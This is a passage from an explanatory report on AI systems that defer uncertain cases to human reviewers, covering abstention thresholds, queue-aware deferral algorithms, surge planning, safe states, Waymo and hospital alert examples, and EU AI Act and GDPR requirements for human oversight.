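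In their main experiments, Wu and colleagues varied the share of cases that each of two decision-makers received. Assigning cases according to each decision-maker's strengths beat random assignment throughout, including when one of the two was a person labelling noisy photographs. This advantage disappears if one decision-maker is better by the same margin on every case, because it then makes no difference which cases each receives.

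More reviewers can make such a system harder to train. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When More Experts Hurt*, show that training with several experts makes it difficult to identify which ones are reliable, and that this worsens the classifier's own predictions. They address this by training on one expert per case, chosen because the evidence suggests that this expert is reliable. Dang, Montreuil and Mever (2026), in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, address the problem that clinicians come and go with their shifts and become less accurate when tired. Their system keeps learning during use from the outcomes of its choices.

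Alves and colleagues warn that a system that sends the hardest cases to the best analyst will make that analyst's error rate look worse, which could be unfair when managers compare performance. They suggest giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases and judging performance on those. They also warn that training the classifier and the deferral rule together can make the classifier perform worst on the cases it usually defers, because training gives those cases little weight. The classifier would have to decide these cases if reviewers became unavailable, so an organisation that expects surges should probably train the classifier and the rule separately.

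### Three ways to set the operating point

An organisation can fix the selective risk and accept the resulting abstention rate, fix the abstention rate and accept the resulting risk, or assign costs to errors and reviews and minimise the total. Franc and colleagues prove that all three methods lead to the same kind of rule, which abstains when the expected loss is above a cut-off and may choose at random when it is exactly at the cut-off. In a normal hour of the running example, a 2.5% risk target and a 5% abstention rate both give a threshold of 0.80, as does a suitable pair of costs.

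According to *MOBA* (2019), a paper on abstention when errors have unequal costs, choosing a threshold to minimise total cost requires a cost for every outcome, including abstention, while limiting the number of abstentions requires only the costs of errors. Setting a risk target doesn't require the cost of review either, but someone has to check enough decisions to estimate the risk.

They also behave very differently when the cases change. Suppose that a shift raises the number of errors the system would make without abstaining from 24 an hour to 60, and that deferring the riskiest cases now has these effects:

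| Cases deferred per hour | System errors left per hour | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 10% |
| 30 | 45 | 7.9% |
| 60 | 34 | 6.3% |
| 120 | 20 | 4.2% |
| 200 | 10 | 2.5% |

An organisation that holds selective risk at 2.5% has to defer 200 cases an hour, but its six reviewers can examine only 36, so the backlog grows by 164 an hour. The method of Saeed and colleagues can defer even more. It tests thresholds on labelled cases, from strict to lenient, and accepts one only with 90% confidence that the error rate among answered cases is below the target. If even the strictest threshold fails, the model abstains on everything, which here would mean 600 cases an hour. After an alarm about a shift, their system also applies the stricter of two thresholds to every case. Both choices make sense for a model on its own, but they send reviewers the most work when something has gone wrong.

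Fixing the abstention rate at 5% protects the reviewers from a larger workload. The system moves its threshold so that 30 cases an hour still fall below it, and the queue looks normal even though errors in the automated stream have risen from 14 an hour to 45. Someone has to check a sample of the automated decisions to detect the rise. By the formula for seeded cases, distinguishing the old error rate from the new one takes roughly 260 checks, or about 43 hours of review, for each period.

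Recalibrating scores to match real error rates wouldn't fix the problem with a fixed abstention rate. That method depends only on how the scores rank the cases, and Rabanser and Papernot show that the usual forms of recalibration hardly change the ranking. Recalibration matters more for the cost-based method, which uses the probabilities themselves.

If reviewers get worse under load, as before, total errors are lowest at 48 deferrals an hour. The system then makes about 38 errors an hour and the reviewers about six, for a total of 44.6. The total under the fixed 5% rate is 46.2, so choosing the best threshold prevents fewer than two errors an hour. The gain is small because there are too few reviewers. If at least 34 were available and their error rate stayed at 4%, they could take all 200 cases, and total errors would fall to 18.

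A sensible compromise is to cap the abstention rate at what reviewers can handle properly and to check a small random sample of automated decisions. The cap protects the quality of review, and the sample shows how many errors the cap lets through. When there are too many, moving the threshold won't be enough, and the organisation needs more reviewers or has to stop making some automated decisions.

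### Planning for a surge

The right threshold and staffing for an average day can be badly wrong for the worst one, so an organisation should work out both in advance:

1. Put a cost on each type of error and on an hour's delay, and write down who bears it.
2. Sort recent cases with known answers by score, and measure how often the system is wrong at each level.
3. Do the same for a surge, using cases from an earlier shift or from a group that the system handles badly.
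4. Measure reviewers' accuracy at normal and at high load, on the screen they really use.
5. Apply the marginal condition to both scenarios, and note the shadow price at the staffing limit.
6. Agree on a normal threshold, a limit for surges and a number of reviewers on call.

In the running example, suppose that 5% of hours look like the shifted hour above and the rest are normal. A seventh permanent reviewer could take six more cases an hour, which would avoid losses of about €76 in a normal hour and about €196 in a shifted one. The weighted average is €82, which is less than the €90 in wages, so a manager planning for the average hour would reject the extra post.

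Reviewers called in only for the surge, by contrast, would each be worth it even at €150 an hour until the team was deferring about 60 cases an hour, which means five people on call. Beyond that, the next six cases are worth only €116. This holds only if the five arrive promptly and know the work, so the organisation would have to train them and keep them in practice.

Steps 1 and 5 can mislead if the organisation counts only its own losses. When arrivals rise from 30 to 34 an hour, the average number of cases waiting goes from about three to more than 14, so each extra deferral adds nearly three hours of waiting, spread over everyone in the queue. If an hour's wait costs an applicant €5, that is about €14 per deferral. If the system has a 20% chance of being wrong on a case and the reviewer 4%, the review avoids an expected loss of €16. The delay cancels most of that benefit, but a lender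 that ignores its applicants' time would count only the €16. In the model of Saketos and colleagues, the system defers only if the expected cost of an error exceeds the full marginal cost of deferral, including the delay to later cases.

Different errors can also harm different people. A bank loses money when it misses a fraud, while an honest applicant suffers when the bank refuses an account. In their central scenarios, Alves and colleagues treat one missed fraud as being as bad as about 17.5 wrongful refusals, a ratio they derived from a 5% limit on wrongful refusals. An applicant would probably choose a different ratio, which would change the threshold.

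A system can meet an overall target while its error rate differs widely between groups. A selective risk of 2.5% could mean 2% for nine-tenths of the cases and 7% for the remaining tenth. A cap on abstentions can also move reviews from one group to another. In the earlier example of a new clinic with much lower scores, a limit of 30 deferrals an hour would give the clinic about 24 of the reviews. The other departments combined would drop from about 27 reviews an hour to six, although their patients had not changed. The organisation could reserve some reviews for each department, but it would have to accept more errors overall if the clinic's cases really were the riskiest.

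## Adjusting to a growing queue, and cases nobody can review

A fixed threshold sends the same cases to reviewers whether they are idle or 60 cases behind. An idle reviewer can look at a slightly doubtful case almost at once, but when 60 cases are waiting, that case gets a late answer and delays the cases behind it. The threshold should therefore fall as the queue grows, so that only the riskier cases go to reviewers. Two groups of researchers have worked out how far it should fall, but their assumptions tend not to hold during a surge.

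### The price of a place in the queue

In the model of Saketos and colleagues, a language model answers questions one at a time or defers them to experts, who share a queue of limited length. The cost of each round is

C_hold × b + C_rev × (1 if deferred) + C_err × (1 if the system answers and is wrong)

where b is the number of questions waiting and C_hold is the cost of keeping one of them waiting for another round. If q is the probability that the system's answer is wrong, the best policy is to defer when

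q × C_err > M(b)

Here M(b), the marginal cost of deferral, is the review cost plus the expected rise in all future costs from making the queue one question longer. The calculation works backwards from the last round, so it accounts for the system deferring less later if the queue is still long. When the queue is full, the system has to answer every question itself.

A simplified version for the running example treats cases as a steady flow and assumes that reviewers are always right. A wrong decision costs €100, a review €15 and an hour's wait €5. An extra case makes the queue one case longer until it next empties, which adds €5 for each hour that takes. It also uses a review place worth €2 to a later case, since the last case to get a place in a normal hour avoids a €17 loss for a €15 review. Together these give:

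| Cases waiting | Time until the queue clears | Marginal cost of deferral | Cases deferred per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | €17 | 36 |
| 12 | 2 hours | €27 | 30 |
| 30 | 2.9 hours | €32 | 12 |
| 60 | 4.2 hours | €38 | 12 |
| 100 | 5.5 hours | €45 | 0 |

The last column is based on the previous section's ranking of the hour's cases. The system would get 42% of the riskiest 12 cases wrong and 28% of the next 18, so once the marginal cost passes €28, only the riskiest 12 are worth deferring.

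With the threshold fixed at 0.80, a backlog of 60 cases takes ten hours to clear, and the cases wait a total of 300 hours. The adjusted rule clears the backlog in about four hours, with 86 hours of waiting. However, the system decides about 35 cases that reviewers would otherwise have seen, and it gets ten of them wrong. Those errors cost about €1,000, while the shorter waits and skipped reviews save about €1,600. If each error cost €200, clearing the queue this fast would cost more than it saves.

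### Learning how far to trust the system

The rule depends on how often the system is wrong at each level of confidence. Saketos and colleagues assume that nobody knows this at the start and that the system can estimate it only from completed reviews. An answer that goes out without review never gets a label.

A system can fail badly if it decides which questions to defer using the share of reviewed answers that were right so far. If the first few reviewed answers at some confidence level happen to be right, the system treats that level as safe and stops deferring those questions. It then receives no more labels for them, so it can't correct its estimate. In 100 runs on one set of mathematics problems, the extra loss from this method was equivalent to between 11 and 10,658 wrong answers, and the runs with fewer deferrals tended to do worse.

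The researchers' algorithm, KL-PBD, avoids this by assuming the worst that the labels still allow. For each confidence level, it finds the lowest accuracy p that satisfies

N × kl(a, p) ≤ log T + log log T

where N is the number of completed reviews, a is the share of right answers among them and T is the total number of rounds. The function kl(a, p) = a log(a/p) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − p)) measures how far apart two accuracies are. The algorithm then applies the deferral rule as if p were the true accuracy.

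Suppose 90% of the reviewed answers at some level were right and T is 100,000. With 10 reviews, the algorithm uses an accuracy of only 15%. This rises to 68% with 100 reviews and 84% with 1,000. Unfamiliar levels therefore get many reviews early on, though fewer when the queue is long.

Saketos and colleagues measure performance by regret, the extra loss compared with the best policy that knows every accuracy in advance. They prove that regret grows only with the logarithm of T if no accuracy is very close to the point where deferring and answering are equally good. In the worst case, it grows roughly with the square root of T times the number of confidence levels. They also prove that no algorithm can do much better in general.

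They tested the algorithm with three small language models on two sets of mathematics problems and one of medical exam questions. Each model answered every question 20 times, and the share of matching answers served as its confidence. The experts completed a review in 35% of rounds, and the queue held at most eight questions. Each waiting question added a penalty per round equal to 3% of the penalty for a wrong answer.

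The fairest comparison is between two versions that learn the same way, except that one ignores the queue until it is full. Over 100,000 medical questions with the largest model, the queue-aware version had a regret of 40 wrong answers and the other had 5,248. In eight of the nine combinations of model and question set, ignoring the queue led to at least 24 times as much regret. The exception was the largest model on school mathematics problems, which it answered correctly 95% of the time, so it rarely needed to defer. When experts answered immediately, the two versions did equally well.

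The large ratios depend partly on the chosen penalties. A full queue of eight adds a penalty equal to 0.24 wrong answers per round, or 24,000 over the whole run, so a system that keeps the queue full is bound to do badly. A smaller penalty for holding cases in the queue would narrow the gap. The experts were also simulated, using the stored right answer in place of a person's judgement.

### Queue-aware review of social media posts

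Content moderation has a similar problem on a much larger scale. Lykouris and Weng cite Facebook figures from 2023 of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts a month for each. In their model, the system immediately keeps or removes each post and can also send it for review. A mistaken decision does harm until a reviewer reverses it or the post is so old that hardly anyone sees it.

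Their algorithm, BACID, treats posts of the same type alike. If r is the expected harm per period from leaving the system's decision uncorrected and ℓ is the post's useful lifetime, the system sends the post for review when

β × r × ℓ ≥ Q

where Q is the number of posts of that type already waiting. The constant β sets how much queueing the system tolerates. The queue length acts as a running estimate of the shadow price from the previous section, so nobody has to forecast arrivals or staffing. When a reviewer becomes free, the system picks the type with the largest product of posts waiting and review speed, and takes the oldest post of that type.

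Lykouris and Weng prove that BACID's average loss exceeds that of an idealised plan with no queueing delays by an amount that grows at most with the square root of the longest post lifetime. If posts stay relevant four times as long, the limit on this extra loss about doubles. Sending every post for review, sending none, or using a fixed threshold can lead to losses that grow in direct proportion to the lifetime.

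In the main simulation, staffing alternated between nine reviewers for 4,000 periods and two for 1,000. Even the larger team could review only three-quarters of the posts, and the smaller team could review a sixth. There were two types of post, usually harmless and borderline. With a lifetime of 500 periods and the recommended β, the rule admits a borderline post if at most five are waiting and a usually harmless post if at most one is waiting.

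BACID's extra loss stayed close to zero throughout, while five policies that ignored the queue did much worse. One of the five was given the arrival rates and the number of reviewers for every period and adjusted its admissions to them, but it couldn't react when posts happened to pile up. This suggests that a good staffing forecast can't replace monitoring the queue.

Late and selective labels cause problems here too. Lykouris and Weng give an example in which text posts are equally likely to be harmful or harmless, while 95% of videos are harmful. Texts stay relevant longer, so their queue is always longer and reviewers never get to the videos. In a simulation of 100,000 periods, a version that favored uncertain types when admitting posts reviewed no videos and never learned that most were harmful.

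The remedy is a small priority queue for learning. If the system can't yet determine whether a type of post is harmful on average, it sends one such post to the front of the line, with at most one there at a time. This takes little review capacity. A review team facing a new kind of case could do the same, since familiar cases may otherwise take priority over a type that nobody has labelled.

### When a surge breaks the assumptions

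Both models assume that reviewers are always right. If reviewers get 4% of cases wrong, each review in the running example saves €4 less, and the system should defer slightly fewer cases. A shorter queue may also keep reviewers from rushing, a benefit neither model includes.

Rubber-stamping is a more serious problem because the system learns from what reviewers enter. Suppose the system is right on 70% of the cases at some confidence level. If reviewers examine half of them properly and approve the rest unread, its recorded accuracy will be 85%. It then defers fewer of these cases, the queue gets shorter, and the change looks like an improvement. An organisation should therefore train the system only on reviews it has reason to trust, such as those done when the queue was short.

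The second assumption is that the system's accuracy at a given confidence level doesn't change. Suppose reviewers have checked 2,000 cases at one level and confirmed the system's answer in 90% of them. A distribution shift then lowers its true accuracy at that level to 60%. After 200 more reviews, the overall confirmation rate is still 87%. If the system had already stopped deferring cases at that level, there would be no new reviews and the estimate would never change.

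Saketos and colleagues assume that the mix of confidence levels stays the same, while Lykouris and Weng let arrival rates and staffing vary without warning. But Lykouris and Weng still assume that the harm from each type of post stays constant, and they name changing harm as a subject for future work. Their algorithm can therefore handle a surge of familiar cases better than cases that look familiar but whose harm has changed.

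Giving recent labels more weight would help, as would sending a small random sample of all cases to review, regardless of the system's confidence or the length of the queue. Deleting the old labels after a shift is riskier. KL-PBD assumes zero accuracy where it has no labels, so it would defer nearly everything until the queue filled up.

### Should the system decide more when it is least reliable?

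The main objection to queue-aware deferral is that lowering the threshold during a surge makes the system decide more cases itself just when a shift may have made it less accurate. In one simulation by Saketos and colleagues, the share of questions answered correctly fell from 99% to 77% as the chance of completing a review in each round fell from 100% to 20%. The model alone would have scored 68%. The average queue stayed below one question throughout, so a manager who watched only the queue would not have noticed the loss of accuracy.

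A case left waiting indefinitely for review isn't safe either. In the shifted hour from the previous section, keeping selective risk at 2.5% meant deferring 200 cases, of which the system would have got 50 wrong. The six reviewers can examine only 36. If they take cases in order of arrival, they correct about nine errors, but if they take the riskiest 36, they correct about 17.

Reviewers could achieve that without a lower threshold by picking the riskiest cases from the long queue. The disagreement is about the other 164 cases an hour, which nobody will review in time. If the system decides them, it gets about 33 wrong, or one in five. At €100 an error, that is an expected loss of €20 per case, the same as four hours of waiting at €5 an hour. New cases face a four-hour wait before the first hour is over, so here it is better to let the system decide.

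If an error costs €10,000, as a missed tumour might, the expected loss is €2,000 and even a wait of several days is better. The calculation also depends on the one-in-five figure, which the organisation may not know during a shift, and on scores that still rank the riskiest cases first.

An organisation can reasonably lower the threshold for decisions that do little harm if wrong and are easy to reverse, provided that it marks the affected cases and later checks a sample of them. For decisions that would do serious harm if wrong or can't be reversed, it needs another option. Neither model includes one, because in both the system decides every case that doesn't go to a reviewer.

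### Safe states

A safe state is a predefined action, such as stopping or holding a decision, for when neither the system nor a reviewer can decide in time. Whether doing nothing is safe depends on the setting. A car that stops in the road avoids a collision but can block an ambulance, as happened in San Francisco. Leaving a benefit claim undecided costs the agency nothing for the moment, but the claimant may be unable to pay the rent.

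| Setting | Possible safe state | Harm it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless car | Pull over and park out of the traffic | There may be no free space nearby |
| Benefit claim | Pay a provisional amount | The claimant may have to repay it |
| Card payment | Hold it and ask the customer to confirm | The customer may be stranded without money |
| Social media post | Limit its spread until review | A harmless post may no longer be topical |
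| Medical scan | Return it to the ordinary reading list | A diagnosis may come late |

Suppose that 80% of deferred benefit claims are valid, each claim is worth €200 a week and decisions will be three weeks late. Holding a claim withholds an average of €480 owed to the claimant. Paying it provisionally risks an average overpayment of €120, some of which the agency can recover. The agency sees only the €120 in its accounts, so it may favour holding claims even though this does more harm overall.

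A safe state can also become unsafe over time. In July 2026, idling Waymo cars ran out of battery in holiday gridlock and blocked traffic for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). A plan for a safe state should therefore specify how long the state can last and who ends it.

### Deadlines and priorities

An expiry rule removes a case from the queue after a set time and applies the safe state. It prevents endless waits, but if it is the only control, it can make people wait needlessly. Suppose 48 cases arrive an hour, reviewers finish 36 and cases expire after an hour. The queue settles at about 48 cases. Each hour, 12 cases expire and the other 36 are reviewed after waiting almost an hour. If the system instead applied the safe state to 12 cases an hour on arrival, reviewers would still examine 36 and hardly anyone would wait.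 The system could also choose the 12 cases for which the safe state does least harm.

What happens when a case's deadline passes matters as much as the deadline itself. If the system's provisional decision then takes effect automatically, the queue has only delayed the decision without anyone checking it. The record should at least show that no one reviewed the case, so that the organisation can count such cases and the person affected can ask for a review.

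Ranking by expected loss, as in the section on alert fatigue, shows reviewers which errors matter most. In a long queue, the harm from delay and the length of the review matter too. Suppose one case loses €30 for every hour it waits and takes 30 minutes to review, while another loses €20 an hour and takes ten minutes. Starting with the first case costs about €28 in total by the time both are finished, while starting with the second costs about €23, so the shorter case should go first even though its delay does less harm per hour.

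When reviewers follow strict priorities during a surge, the lowest-ranked cases never reach them. With 48 arrivals and 36 reviews an hour, 12 cases an hour are left out, and they may always come from the same kind of applicant. Setting a maximum wait for every case, or reserving a few review slots for the oldest ones, limits this problem.

### Extra capacity and pausing the service

Reserve staff help most if the organisation calls them early, but an early trigger also causes false alarms. By the queueing formula for the running example, 12 or more cases are waiting about 7% of the time in normal conditions, and 24 or more about 0.7% of the time. In a surge of 48 cases an hour, the queue reaches 12 after about an hour and 24 after about two. Suppose five extra reviewers need an hour to arrive. If they are called when the queue reaches 12, the backlog is about 24 when they start, and the full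 team clears it in an hour and 20 minutes. If they are called at 24, the backlog is 36 and takes two hours to clear.

A simpler second system can handle some of the cases that people can't get to. It might be a short list of rules for one well-understood situation, such as accepting scans from a new machine once a technician has checked its settings. It is useful only if it doesn't fail for the same reasons as the first system. A second model trained on the same old data may answer unfamiliar cases confidently and get the same ones wrong as the first system.

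Pausing the service stops new cases but doesn't clear those already waiting, so it works best before the backlog is large. An organisation can also pause only the part that causes trouble. In November 2026, Waymo recalled its fleet of 4,488 vehicles after 11 incidents in about six weeks involving closed freeway lanes. None caused a collision or injury. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the remedy for now is to keep the cars off freeways. California had already banned them from its freeways, so the restriction was not entirely the company's choice, but the cars could keep working on other roads.

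### Michigan pauses its sepsis alerts

The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first Covid-19 hospitalisation, according to Wong and colleagues. The pause coincided with the rise in alerts that the researchers later measured.

The pause immediately relieved nurses of all the alerts, at a time when more than a quarter of hospitalised Covid-19 patients needed a transfer to intensive care or died. Wong and colleagues point out that many hospitals built their follow-up procedures around bacterial sepsis, so even an accurate alert might have led to the wrong response for a patient with Covid-19.

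Without alerts, staff risked noticing some cases of sepsis later. The study didn't evaluate the model's accuracy, so it can't show how many useful warnings the hospital lost. There was little evidence that the warnings had been saving lives, since studies up to 2021 had not shown that sepsis warning systems reliably improve patients' outcomes.

Switching off the alerts was tolerably safe because nurses and doctors were still looking after the patients, but switching off a system that makes the only decision on a case would leave the case undecided. Michigan could instead have raised the score needed for an alert, which would have kept the most urgent warnings, but a threshold chosen in a hurry for a new disease could have been too high or too low. Wong and colleagues conclude that hospitals using AI need to be able to assess and disable alerts quickly.

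### Waymo stops asking at dark junctions

Since the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's cars no longer need to send queries about dark traffic lights during a regional power cut. The company can now notify its whole fleet of the outage, a Waymo director said at the city hearing reported by Wang.

This removes a large group of requests that share a cause and tend to arrive together, which frees remote staff to deal with cars that have other problems. Adding agents would also have shortened the queue, but the company would have needed enough of them for the worst evening of the year.

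The cars lose a second opinion from agents, which Waymo says it introduced "out of an abundance of caution". Its value depended on how often agents told a car not to cross. If they nearly always confirmed the car's plan, the checks added delay and little safety. If they stopped one crossing in 100, up to 70 of the cars' 7,000 crossings that Saturday could have needed stopping, depending on how many involved a request. Waymo could work this out from its own records.

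The new arrangement also replaces many separate judgements with one, so a mistaken message to the fleet affects every car that receives it, rather than the single junction endangered when an agent wrongly approves a crossing. The message can include the power cut but not conditions at each junction. During the blackout, police had to direct traffic by hand at some junctions, and a car that treats one of these as an ordinary four-way stop may ignore the officer.

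Rivers reports that the second of the November 2026 recalls covered Waymo cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, notes that officers may direct traffic by hand because of a busy event or an outage, and that a car may lose sight of the officer. Neither report links the recall to the new rule for dark junctions, so it is not evidence that the rule caused any incident. Still, the recall suggests that a car should probably ask for help when an officer is directing traffic at a dark junction. An exception to the rule for junctions with a person in the road would keep that check and still remove most of the requests.

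### Alarm limits in process industries

Chemical plants and refineries have long had to decide how many alarms one operator can handle. Their standards offer a precedent for stating review capacity before a surge. The best-known guide is EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), from an association of companies that use engineering equipment, now in its fourth edition. An article on the website of Emerson, which sells control systems, lists typical limits for each operator:

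| Measure | Target | Take action above |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms per ten minutes, on average | 1 to 2 | 3 |
| Alarms per hour, on average | under 12 | 18 |
| Alarms per day, on average | under 288 | 432 |
| Ten-minute periods with more than ten alarms | under 1% | 5% |

The last row is needed because a flood of alarms may not show up in an average. Suppose an operator gets six alarms an hour for seven hours and then 72 in the eighth, spread evenly within each hour. The average is about 14 an hour, which is above the target but below the action limit. But six of the 48 ten-minute periods, or 12.5%, have more than ten alarms. Chemical Engineering magazine gives a similar example, in which an average of 16.5 alarms an hour "might not raise concern" although a timeline shows long periods of unacceptable performance.

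The standards also use different levels for the start and end of an overload. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, takes its definition of an alarm flood from them. A flood starts when alarms arrive faster than the operator can manage effectively, such as more than ten in ten minutes, and ends only when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. The gap prevents a plant from moving in and out of its emergency procedure every few minutes.

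The numerical limits for alarms don't apply to review queues. An operator may deal with an alarm in a minute or two, but a case in the running example takes ten, so 12 an hour would be twice what one reviewer can examine. Meeting an alarm target also doesn't show that operators respond correctly. The structure of the limits is more useful than their values because it includes a stated load for each person, a separate count of peaks and a point, fixed in advance, at which somebody must act.

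The example team could aim for five cases an hour per reviewer and require action above 5.5, because each reviewer can properly examine only six. Surge measures could begin when 24 cases are waiting and end when fewer than six are. The manager would also need to name the person who may lower the threshold, call in staff or pause the service, since a limit has little effect if nobody on duty has the authority to act on it.

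## What European law requires of the human backup

European law on AI requires that people can effectively oversee certain systems and that organisations assign competent people to do so. It doesn't set how many cases one person may handle, whereas the alarm standards for process plants give a number of alarms per operator. Data protection law adds a separate test that already applies. If a reviewer's check is only a formality, the decision may legally count as fully automated.

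### Which systems, and from when

The EU's AI Act places most of its duties on high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as assessing creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits, or because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products. The Omnibus left the articles on risk management, oversight, robustness and deployers' duties unchanged.

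Machinery, cars and aircraft mostly follow the rules of their own sectors, so these articles would not directly govern the remote assistants of a driverless taxi. Systems already on the market before the new dates are also exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private lender could therefore keep using an old model after 2027 without meeting the new duties. The exemption is awkward because a model that nobody has updated is more likely to receive cases unlike its training data.

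### Providers and deployers

The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. Four articles of the amended text matter most for reviewers: Article 9 on risk management, Article 14 on human oversight, Article 15 on accuracy and robustness, and Article 26 on deployers.

| Subject | Provider's duty | Deployer's duty |
|---|---|---|
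| Risk | Identify foreseeable risks, reduce them by design where feasible, and test the system before sale | Use the system according to its instructions |
| Oversight | Build a system that people can understand, override and stop | Assign people with competence, training, authority and support |
| Robustness | Make the system as resilient as possible, and state its accuracy in the instructions | Check that input data is relevant and representative, where the deployer controls it |
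| Monitoring | Collect and analyse data from the system's use | Monitor the system, report risks and incidents, and suspend use if necessary |

Under Article 14, the provider must enable reviewers to notice anomalies, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state. These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves room for argument about how much is enough.

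The provider must also enable reviewers to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness may not help much, since the clinicians tested by Jabbour and colleagues may have misread abstentions despite an explanation. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, call the division of responsibility for reducing this bias asymmetric. The provider must meet the awareness requirement, although the deployer controls the workload and performance targets.

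Article 14 doesn't fit abstentions perfectly, because it mostly concerns people who monitor or correct a system's output, and an abstaining system has withheld its decision. Deferral could still be one of the oversight measures a provider builds in. But a reviewer in the running example who decides the 30 deferred cases an hour isn't watching the other 570, so a review queue alone probably doesn't satisfy the article.

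Article 15 permits backups but does not require them. It allows providers to achieve robustness through "technical redundancy solutions, which may include backup or fail-safe plans". *Recital 75* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) gives the example of a mechanism that safely interrupts a system when it operates outside predetermined boundaries. This describes a safe state well, but a recital only helps to interpret the law and creates no duty. It is doubtful whether a team of reviewers counts as technical redundancy, although Article 15 separately requires organisational measures. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions.

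Article 9 gives providers a reason to study surges in abstentions before they happen. Providers must test a system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance, and the abstention rate on shifted data could be one such metric. VDE's *Risk Management for High‑risk AI Systems* (2026) describes a new standard, EN 18228, that turns Article 9 into a structured process. Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. Although a provider can't hire staff for its customers, it can warn them that abstentions rose from 5% to 26% in a test.

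### Changing the threshold or suspending the system

A deployer must follow the provider's instructions, so lowering the threshold during a surge can have legal consequences. Under Article 25, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a deployer that substantially modifies the system also takes on the provider's duties. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose. Adjusting the threshold as the queue changes is therefore legally safer if the provider has tested a range of values and included that range in the instructions.

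The deployer must suspend the system if it has reason to think that using it as instructed may create an unreasonable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. In the running example, suspension would leave people to decide all 600 cases an hour, which would take 100 reviewers at ten minutes a case. A deployer with six reviewers would therefore also need to plan a safe state for nearly all of those cases.

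### Does the Act require enough reviewers?

The Act sets no response time or case limit for human reviewers, and it sets a minimum number of reviewers only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. If every deferred case in the running example needed two full examinations, reviewer utilisation would rise from 83% to 167%.

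The argument for an implied duty to provide enough review capacity begins with the word "effectively". People must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use, including during its busiest hours. A reviewer who has two minutes for a ten-minute case is unlikely to recognise a wrong decision, even with the power to reject it. Article 26 also requires deployers to give reviewers the "necessary support", which arguably includes time. Deployers can foresee surges, at least after the first one. EU courts also often prefer an interpretation that gives a rule practical effect.

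One argument against reading a workload limit into the law is that lawmakers set a minimum of two people for biometric matches, so they could have set a workload limit too if they had wanted one. Another is that Article 14 mainly governs how providers design systems, and a deployer can understaff even a well-designed system. Article 26 also expressly leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures. Finally, it would be unfair to fine a company for missing a staffing level that nobody had specified.

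The objection is convincing against any fixed staffing level, but weaker against a duty to keep the work within what the available reviewers can do. A deployer can meet that duty without hiring anyone, by holding some cases in a safe state, pausing part of the service or, within the provider's instructions, changing the threshold. On this reading, the example team wouldn't break the law just because 48 cases arrived in an hour when it could review 36. It would be in a much weaker position if it knew that such surges happened, had no plan for them, and let reviewers approve cases unread. No court has tested either interpretation of these duties, which don't yet apply.

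### Guidance on workload

More detail may come from the Commission, which must write guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems and on deployers' duties. The Omnibus also requires it to publish guidance on providers' monitoring plans, with a template, by 2 September 2027, only three months before the first high-risk duties begin.

A European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, prEN 18229-1, was still in development in December 2025, according to a non-binding guide by AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisor. The guide states that the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more demanding its testing and governance should be. A deployer that lets the system decide more cases during a surge could apply this principle by checking a larger sample of those cases afterwards.

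The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, has gone further on workload. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes:

- a maximum workload for each reviewer per shift
- no other tasks during oversight work
- "cool-down" periods after high-stakes or distressing decisions
- measurement of average reaction times
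- authority to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal

The checklist is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, not a test of legal compliance, and each institution sets its own maximum. The law firm DLA Piper considers the checklist useful for companies too.

Some of its suggestions would take up a lot of reviewer capacity. It suggests auditing a sample of decision logs, for example 10%. In the running example, that would be 60 cases an hour, which would need ten full-time reviewers if each check took as long as a review. Even a 1% sample would fill all six spare review places in a normal hour. An organisation would need separate auditors or a much quicker check.

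The EDPS also warns that a system needing frequent human intervention to work properly is poorly designed and shouldn't go into production. Planned deferral is different from constantly repairing a system's mistakes, and a 5% abstention rate could be a sign of caution. But if a system defers a quarter of its cases for months, it is hard to defend by saying that people will decide those cases. The provider would need to fix the model or limit the cases the system accepts.

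### When human involvement doesn't count

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions, such as refusing a loan, that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make them only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them, or the person has given explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision. These rules still apply alongside the AI Act, and they also cover systems that the Act doesn't class as high-risk.

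According to the consultation document *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a decision is "solely" automated if there is no meaningful human intervention. Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities revised in 2018, an organisation can't avoid the rules by fabricating human involvement. The review must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

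This test applies to each decision separately. If reviewers in the running example properly examine 15 of the 30 deferred cases and approve the rest unread, the unread 15 probably count as solely automated decisions. A provisional decision that takes effect because its review deadline has passed probably does too. A European insurer whose doctors signed denials in batches, as Cigna's reportedly did, would struggle to show that a person had made each decision.

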